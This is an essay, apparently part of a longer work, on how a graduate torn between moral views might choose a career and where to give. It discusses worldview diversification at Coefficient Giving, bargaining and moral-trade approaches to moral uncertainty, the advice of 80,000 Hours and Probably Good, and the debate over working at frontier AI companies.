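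Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews. They emphasize measurable gains in health and wellbeing, often for the world's poorest people; preventing global catastrophes; scientific and technological progress; and extending moral concern to animals. The main argument for dividing money among them is that there may be no common scale for comparing them. A second argument applies even if there is such a scale. Each worldview has a limited number of excellent opportunities, so a very large funder that backed only one would end up funding weak projects there while strong projects elsewhere went unfunded.

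Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Coefficient Giving as an apparent case of Proportionality, but the resemblance is loose. The funder allocates money partly by how credible it finds each worldview, but says it has no precise formula. Its recent budgets have also changed for reasons other than moral credence. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to AI safety and related work rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It attributes the increase to rapid progress in AI and the prospect of new donors, for whom it wants the field to be ready.

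Global health funding has grown too. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year to programs recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). One aim was to make the last dollar spent through GiveWell as cost-effective as that of its other global health grants, which is how someone maximizing expected value would reason. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, also saw the extra GiveWell funding as a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification, while a colleague thought the cost-effectiveness comparison already accounted for its benefits.

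In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes that the organization has tried to equalize the returns on the last dollar spent within causes and "sometimes across" them, and that it still faces zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews. So in practice, it compares costs and benefits where it thinks it has a common measure and otherwise relies on judgment.

### When splitting goes wrong

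Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant defend proportional division but show that a naive version can be disastrous. In their Mining Safari case, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. You are evenly divided between Peter Singer's view, on which saving a canary is as good as saving a giraffe, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it is a quarter as good. Blocking the giraffes' shaft is worth 10 on both views. Blocking the canaries' shaft is worth 20 on Singer's view and 5 on Kagan's. If you block neither, some animals of each kind survive, which is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's. If you split your bricks between the shafts, debris washes in and every animal dies.

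In another case, Procreation, a donor is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. The first view favors a fertility charity and the second a contraception charity. If she splits her money between the charities, their effects cancel out, even though buying bed nets against malaria would do some good on both views.

To fix this, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose Moral Marketplace Theory. Each moral theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of your resources equal to your credence in the theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like, and they make a deal only if it is better according to every theory. If several such deals are possible, the Nash solution selects one, using the proportional split as the disagreement point, which is the outcome if they make no deal.

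A disagreement about procreation illustrates this. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. The total utilitarian's score is 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* and the anti-natalist's is −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*. Splitting the money evenly between fertility and contraception gives both of them zero. Giving it all to malaria gives both of them 3, and no other division has a larger product of gains, so all the money goes to malaria bed nets.

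This theory also differs from the earlier bargaining model in its disagreement point. Suppose the banker's global health theory values donations at the square root of their size, and her other theory values them in proportion to size. With worst scores as the disagreement point, the earlier model would give global health only 43% of her money, despite her 60% credence in that theory. In the marketplace version she keeps the 60:40 split, because any change would be worse according to one of the theories.

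For choices that can't be split, each representative instead holds a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals your credence in its theory, and the winner decides. The representatives can make contracts before the draw. In Mining Safari, the lottery is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's, and both representatives do better by agreeing to block neither shaft. For the graduate, the lottery is worth 6 on one view and 40 on the other, so both representatives do better with a contract for pandemic preparedness, which is worth 7 and 70.

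If no deal is possible, the lottery decides. Someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of having to push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which you do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. This removes the randomness, but if the graduate had to choose between global health and AI safety, she would go into global health however much was at stake on the total view. In such cases the second version ignores the stakes, as my favorite theory does.

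Kaczmarek and colleagues also suggest how to choose which decisions to bargain over together: treat any plan that a person can decide on now as one option. Jenny can make both of her choices at once, so she should let two die and fund work on extinction risk. This is a reasonable start, although it depends on an account of what people can decide, which they leave for later work. The graduate can plausibly settle on a job and a plan for her donations together, but not on everything she will do for forty years.

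### Moral trade

People with different moral views can also make real deals. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for a larger gain by their own moral standards.

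Even opponents can trade. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and another plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, they could both give the money to Oxfam instead. The imaginary representatives in Procreation make the same kind of deal.

The main practical obstacle to moral trade is trust, and Ord distinguishes two kinds. Factual trust is confidence that the other person is keeping the bargain. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, but friends can ask each other, donors can show receipts, and strangers could put up money they would lose if they cheated. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other person wouldn't have done the same thing without the bargain. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria's donation does nothing to help animals. No contract can fix this, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done. Ord thinks the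 problem is smallest when the trade covers a short period and the parties know each other well.

One attempt to build a market for such trades failed for a different reason. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge was designed to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send the matched money to charity. Its founder, Eric Zolt, asked the Federal Election Commission for advice on the rules for political donations, but the commissioners split 3–3 and could not give a clear answer. The site went offline before anyone could trade.

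Bargaining within one person differs from trade between people in several ways. Victoria and Paul can each walk away from a deal and default to what they would have done without it. Ord notes that moral uncertainty has no counterpart to this default, and the marketplace theory has to supply one by assigning each moral theory a share of the resources. Trust is not a problem within one person, because the representatives are imaginary and can't cheat. Bargaining power in trade depends on what each person has to offer, so a rich fanatic may have a great deal of it, but within one person it depends partly on that person's credences, so a view they find absurd gets almost none.

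### Why a career is harder to divide

Lloyd's banker has an easy case because both her theories favor the same job, so she splits only her money. The graduate's views favor different jobs, and a job is hard to split. Someone who spends three days a week on malaria and two on AI safety is unlikely to become very good at either.

Coefficient Giving's argument from diminishing returns also applies only weakly to her, because one worker can almost never use up the best opportunities in a field the way a funder with a billion dollars can. Coefficient Giving says it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on a single area.

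Ord discusses a similar difficulty in trade, where two people could achieve more by working together on one project, but each prefers their own. He suggests that they could alternate between the projects, flip a coin, or choose one project and have the person who prefers it redirect some donations to the other's preferred charity. The graduate could adapt each of these to her career.

Alternating would mean dividing her career over time. If every year did equal good, 24 years in global health followed by 16 in AI safety would be worth 6 points on the first view and 40 on the total view. Both scores are lower than those for pandemic preparedness, and they leave out what she would lose by starting again in a new field at midlife. Alternating makes more sense if pandemic preparedness is unavailable, or if she expects to learn something that will change her credences. The order also matters.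 Coefficient Giving thinks that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, in which case leaving AI safety until last could be too late.

Donations let her work in one cause and still contribute to the other. Suppose her career donations to a cause would do a tenth as much good as a career in it. A global health job with donations to AI safety would then be worth 10 points on each view. An AI safety job with donations to global health would be worth 1 on the first view and 100 on the total view. Neither option comes close to dividing her efforts 60:40, and the value of the hedge depends on how much she earns and how well money can substitute for her work.

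The coin flip looks less reckless for a community than for one person. If a thousand graduates with her credences each ran the 60:40 lottery, about 600 would go into global health and 400 into AI safety. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt resist this defense of randomizing because it takes an answer to what one uncertain person should do and uses it to solve a coordination problem among many. A community could also reach the same division without lotteries if people chose jobs that suited their skills and interests and paid attention to what others were doing.

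Two graduates with different moral views could trade careers if each were better suited to the work the other thought more important. But each would have to trust that the other wouldn't have chosen that career anyway and would keep the bargain for decades.

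## How 80,000 Hours and Probably Good turn this into advice

Two organizations advise people in the graduate's position. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill cofounded, publishes a ranked list of the world's problems and now focuses on AI. Probably Good covers more causes and is more hesitant to say which matters most.

Todd's article on moral uncertainty for 80,000 Hours also uses the example of a diner choosing between foie gras and risotto. In his version, she has credence 0.55 that animals don't matter morally and 0.45 that eating the foie gras would be deeply wrong. The theory she finds more likely treats the two dishes as equally good. Todd thinks the risotto is clearly better, and he advises people to consider a range of moral views and do what seems best on balance.

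The example is easy because the risotto is no worse on either view. Gustafsson and Torpman's version of "my favorite theory" also selects it, since the next most credible theory breaks ties. A diner who slightly preferred foie gras would be a better test, because under "my favorite theory" she should order it despite a 45% chance that this is seriously wrong.

Todd says that how to work out what is best on balance is highly debated, and he doesn't offer a method. He thinks one likely result is moral caution: if a plausible view implies an act is extremely wrong, we should probably not do it, even if other views imply it is good. He also lists several effects on 80,000 Hours' advice. People who think wellbeing is probably what matters should still give other values some weight, and everyone should be very wary of acts that common sense condemns. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results,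 should avoid serious violations of rights, and non-consequentialists should try harder to do enormous amounts of good by consequentialist standards.

The remaining effect is the most relevant to the graduate. Todd says moral uncertainty makes 80,000 Hours more confident in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He argues that giving the total view some weight means you should act as if longtermism is correct, even if there is a reasonable chance that the total view is wrong.

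### How much weight is enough

Whether Todd is right depends on how the graduate weighs the views. Suppose she has 10% credence in the total view and uses the scores in her original table to choose between global health and AI safety. If she compares the scores across views at face value, AI safety gets 0.1 × 100 = 10 and global health gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. She should then go into AI safety, as Todd's claim implies, and the same is true whenever her credence in the total view is above one in eleven. If she rescales the views to have equal spread, global health wins until her credence in the total view passes one half. If she uses a bargaining method, with the worst score on each view as the disagreement point, she gets a lottery with a 90% chance of global health.

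So Todd leaves the method open but draws a conclusion that only some methods support. Comparing stakes at face value is reasonable for this pair of views, because both agree about benefits to present people. The comparison is harder to defend for someone torn between the total view and a theory of rights. Besides the total view, Todd's conclusion requires the graduate to believe that her work can improve the distant future and that the lives in it would be good. Her score of 100 for AI safety already assumes both.

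### From values to a ranking

80,000 Hours compares problems by their scale, neglectedness and solvability. In 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, these three factors multiply together. One way to write the product is

good done per extra worker = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra worker)

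The factors on the right are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. An earlier revision of the framework, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, defined solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. If 1,000 people work on a problem and doubling that number would solve 10% of it, one more person adds 0.1% to the effort and solves roughly 0.01% of the problem. If 100,000 people already worked on it, one more person would solve a hundredth as much.

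Moral views affect the advice mainly through judgments of a problem's scale. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilization recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if only present people count, but far worse if future generations count too. Likewise, the scale of factory farming depends on how much animals matter.

80,000 Hours estimates that working on one of the best global health programs could do 100 times as much good as working on a typical social issue in the United States. It thinks that work on AI risks is "plausibly" another 100 times better, because these risks are existential in scale and receive less than 1% of the investment that global health does. In 2016 it used numerical scores. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that these scores put AI risk more than a thousand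 times above health in developing countries. Readers could take a quiz to see how their own assumptions changed the result.

80,000 Hours later dropped the scores. In a reply under *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent*, it explained that the calculations weren't driving its views and gave a misleading sense of precision. That is a good reason to drop them, but it makes substituting her own credences harder for the graduate. Instead, 80,000 Hours describes how the list would change if she rejected some of the assumptions behind it. It names four: that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as humans) may come soon and transform the world; that catastrophic and existential risks deserve priority; that all future generations matter; and that work with very uncertain results can still be worth doing for its expected value.

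| Assumptions | Likely top problems |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' own | Loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, engineered pandemics |
| Future people and animals don't count, but AGI will be transformative and could arrive as soon as 2030 | Plausibly still AI and pandemics |
| All four rejected, animals count | Factory farming and global health rise, AI stands out less |
| All four rejected, animals don't count | Perhaps global health |

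The second row matters most for the graduate. 80,000 Hours thinks the view that only present people count might well favor AI safety too, although her original table gives AI safety the lowest score on that view. It says that cutting the risk of everyone's death by 1% would be equivalent to saving about 80 million people now alive, and it estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks from AI. If their careers together cut the risk by one percentage point, the average career would save 8,000 present people in expectation, compared with the 1,000 assumed earlier for a career in global health. The two careers would break even if the whole field cut the risk by an eighth of a percentage point.

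Nobody has measured how much the field reduces the risk, and an additional worker may achieve less than the average one, but these doubts are empirical. If the graduate accepted 80,000 Hours' view of the facts, most of her moral conflict would disappear, and she would hardly need a rule for handling moral uncertainty.

### The shift to AGI

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three empirical reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, people have a chance to influence it before laws and norms settle, and 80,000 Hours can help more people do so. The organisation's moral views affect how much the new evidence matters, but it says those views didn't change. It had ranked AI risk first since 2016.

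Until January 2026, the announcement referred to AGI "by 2030". 80,000 Hours now says "within the next decade" and thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. This makes the matter less urgent, but most people alive today will still be alive in 2035, so the threat to them remains. For a graduate who needs several years of training, a later date may strengthen the case for AI safety, because she would have more time to contribute.

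The decision has drawbacks, some of which 80,000 Hours acknowledged at the time. It now does little or no research on careers in causes unrelated to AI, so those causes will be more neglected. It still ranks global health and factory farming, but warns that its views on them will rest mainly on old research and probably won't stay current. In June 2025 it also removed global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most, from its list of problems. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) says this avoids confusing problems with approaches to solving them, and 80,000 Hours still considers the research very important.

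### Probably Good's approach

Probably Good set out to help people do as much good as possible given their own values, circumstances and motivations. According to its founding announcement, *Introducing Probably Good*, it accommodates people who favor different causes as long as their preferences fit its principles. When a commenter on *New core career advice series from Probably Good* later asked how it differs from 80,000 Hours, Probably Good replied that it gives relatively more weight to moral uncertainty, worldview diversification and doubts about the evidence. It therefore focuses on "information and tools for making career decisions rather than final conclusions". It added that it tends to send committed longtermists to 80,000 Hours, which has specialized in the causes they favor.

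Probably Good does make judgments about causes. In February 2026, it called farmed animal welfare "one of the most important cause areas out there", and it has also published an article on how advanced AI could produce dangerous technologies faster than people can prepare for them. But a reader could accept both claims and still not know which cause to prioritize.

This suits someone who already knows which values she wants to act on, but it helps the graduate less because she doesn't. If an adviser asks for her values and she names the view she finds most plausible, the advice she gets will resemble that of "my favorite theory". To avoid this, she has to tell the adviser how her credence is divided and decide how to weigh the views. Probably Good's breadth makes more sense as a policy for an organization whose readers disagree, since it can help each of them without first settling who is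 right.

In an early planning document, Probably Good argued that, given moral uncertainty and a more "outside view" approach, work on all the causes it planned to cover could plausibly be incredibly important. It also hoped that covering a broad range of causes would attract people who disagreed with common views in effective altruism, the movement to do good as effectively as possible, and who might reconsider their own views over time. Some might start with an easier career change and later consider "top priority paths", a strategy the document calls "foot in the door". This aim is legitimate, but it assumes that some paths are better than others, so breadth adopted for outreach shouldn't count as evidence that the causes are equally promising.

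### Jobs at AI companies

If the graduate chooses AI safety, she may also have to decide whether it is right to work for one of the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated August 2024) answers that "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs in safety research, governance and information security are among the best available for reducing the risk of catastrophe. But it thinks most jobs at these companies, from making models larger to marketing and fundraising, mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems. It advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about the company being a force for good.

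It also rejects the common excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. A company probably offers you the job because it expects you to do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, you would probably do more harm than they would. Even if the same harm would happen regardless, there is a strong commonsense case against being the one who does it. This is close to Todd's moral caution, though 80,000 Hours calls it too dogmatic to say that nobody may ever risk harm to do more good.

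Suppose a safety job at a company would do 20 points more good than the graduate's best alternative, if only consequences matter. On a second view, it is wrong to help a company whose products endanger everyone, and taking the job is 100 points worse than the alternative. If points are comparable across the two views, averaging favors the job as long as her credence in the second view is below one in six. If a nonprofit or government institute offers almost equally useful work, so that the company job is only 5 points better, averaging favors turning it down at any credence above one in twenty-one. The better her outside options, the more her choice resembles the diner's. 80,000 Hours reports that there are many more such options than before.

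Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, takes a firmer position in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an appeal to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, and he says he isn't judging those who stay. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and he says none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. He invites safety-minded staff to join organizations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded.

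Much of this disagreement is empirical. Bengio was responding to incidents in which companies lost control of AI agents, and these incidents happened after 80,000 Hours last revised its review in depth. People who take the risks seriously have also made opposite career moves. Carlsmith left the funder now called Coefficient Giving to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). In September 2026, Benton announced a move from Anthropic's safety team to METR, which evaluates AI systems independently (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety.

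Bengio also writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". This would be hard to follow as a moral rule, because leaving a company could carry a risk too. If a safety researcher's work was preventing harm, quitting might be wrong on some plausible view. Moral caution works best when one option is safe on every plausible view, as the risotto is, and a researcher who already works at a company may have no such option.

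### Criticism and replies

*We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rankings of causes rest on philosophical evidence too weak to justify much confidence. The graduate's case supports this, since three methods of weighing the same credences led to three different careers. An anti-realist, who thinks there are no objective moral truths, might answer that whatever she values is right by her own standards, so she has nothing to be uncertain about. One commenter on the post thinks anti-realism is obviously true but rejects this "anything goes" version and has some sympathy for the post's conclusion.

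80,000 Hours replies to critics of ranking that people who refuse to compare problems still end up favoring some over others, just without much thought, and that careful guesses do better than random ones. This justifies making a ranking but not being confident in it, and 80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that its own order is wrong in some ways. It would give the graduate a stronger reply by arguing that AI safety may rank first even if only present people count, since that argument relies much less on disputed philosophy.

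Another criticism is that concentrating on one cause is too risky. A commenter on *The train to crazy town* contrasts worldview diversification with maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which can mean going "all in" on one option, and thinks the latter may suit ideal agents but is too risky for the rest of us. 80,000 Hours responds by considering the "world portfolio". Most of the world's effort already goes elsewhere, so a person who moves into a neglected cause brings the overall division of effort closer to the ideal, even though her own career is undiversified.

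This is a good reply as long as the cause stays neglected. By the formula above, if the number of people working on AI safety grew tenfold and nothing else changed, one more person would do a tenth as much good. Advisers and funders in the same community can also move toward AI at the same time, as Coefficient Giving's growing AI budget and 80,000 Hours' shift suggest. 80,000 Hours agrees that people should spread out across problems as returns diminish, and that trying new problems can produce useful information for others. It adds that a job that fits someone well can have 100 times the impact of one that doesn't, which could outweigh a difference in how the causes rank.

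80,000 Hours expected some people to object to its 2025 shift because they disagreed about how soon AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. It expected others to think it did more good by covering many causes, whatever their views on AI. It accepts that it is "taking a bet" that might fail, but thinks the bet is right in expectation. It names Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers among the organizations that can serve other readers. Those alternatives reduce what is lost by narrowing its focus, but a reader who starts with 80,000 Hours needs to know that this focus reflects a judgment about AI that she might not share.

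Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to stop them and too willing to let AI take over the future. 80,000 Hours grew out of the effective altruism movement. It discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This connection is a reason to get a second opinion about jobs at those companies, but it doesn't show that 80,000 Hours' advice is wrong, and its review urges readers to question what the companies tell them.

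### Does the advice improve choices?

There is little evidence that this advice helps people achieve more than they otherwise would. 80,000 Hours' current guide includes success stories, such as Neel Nanda's. He was a mathematics student who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. 80,000 Hours introduced him to AI safety researchers and helped him find internships, and he now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally. He was skeptical of longtermism but decided that AGI threatened people alive today. His story shows that the advice can change a career, but it doesn't show what he would have achieved without it or how typical he is.

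According to Probably Good's early document, more than half of the participants in a 2018 survey of effective altruists named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved. 80,000 Hours also warned about catastrophic pandemics in 2014 and put AI at the top of its list in 2016. This foresight is some reason to trust its judgment about which risks are coming, but not its judgment about how much future people or animals matter.

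A controlled trial could show whether advice changes which jobs graduates take. To find out whether it also leads them to do more good, researchers would have to compare careers in fields such as global health and AI safety, which would require answering the moral questions that made the graduates seek advice.
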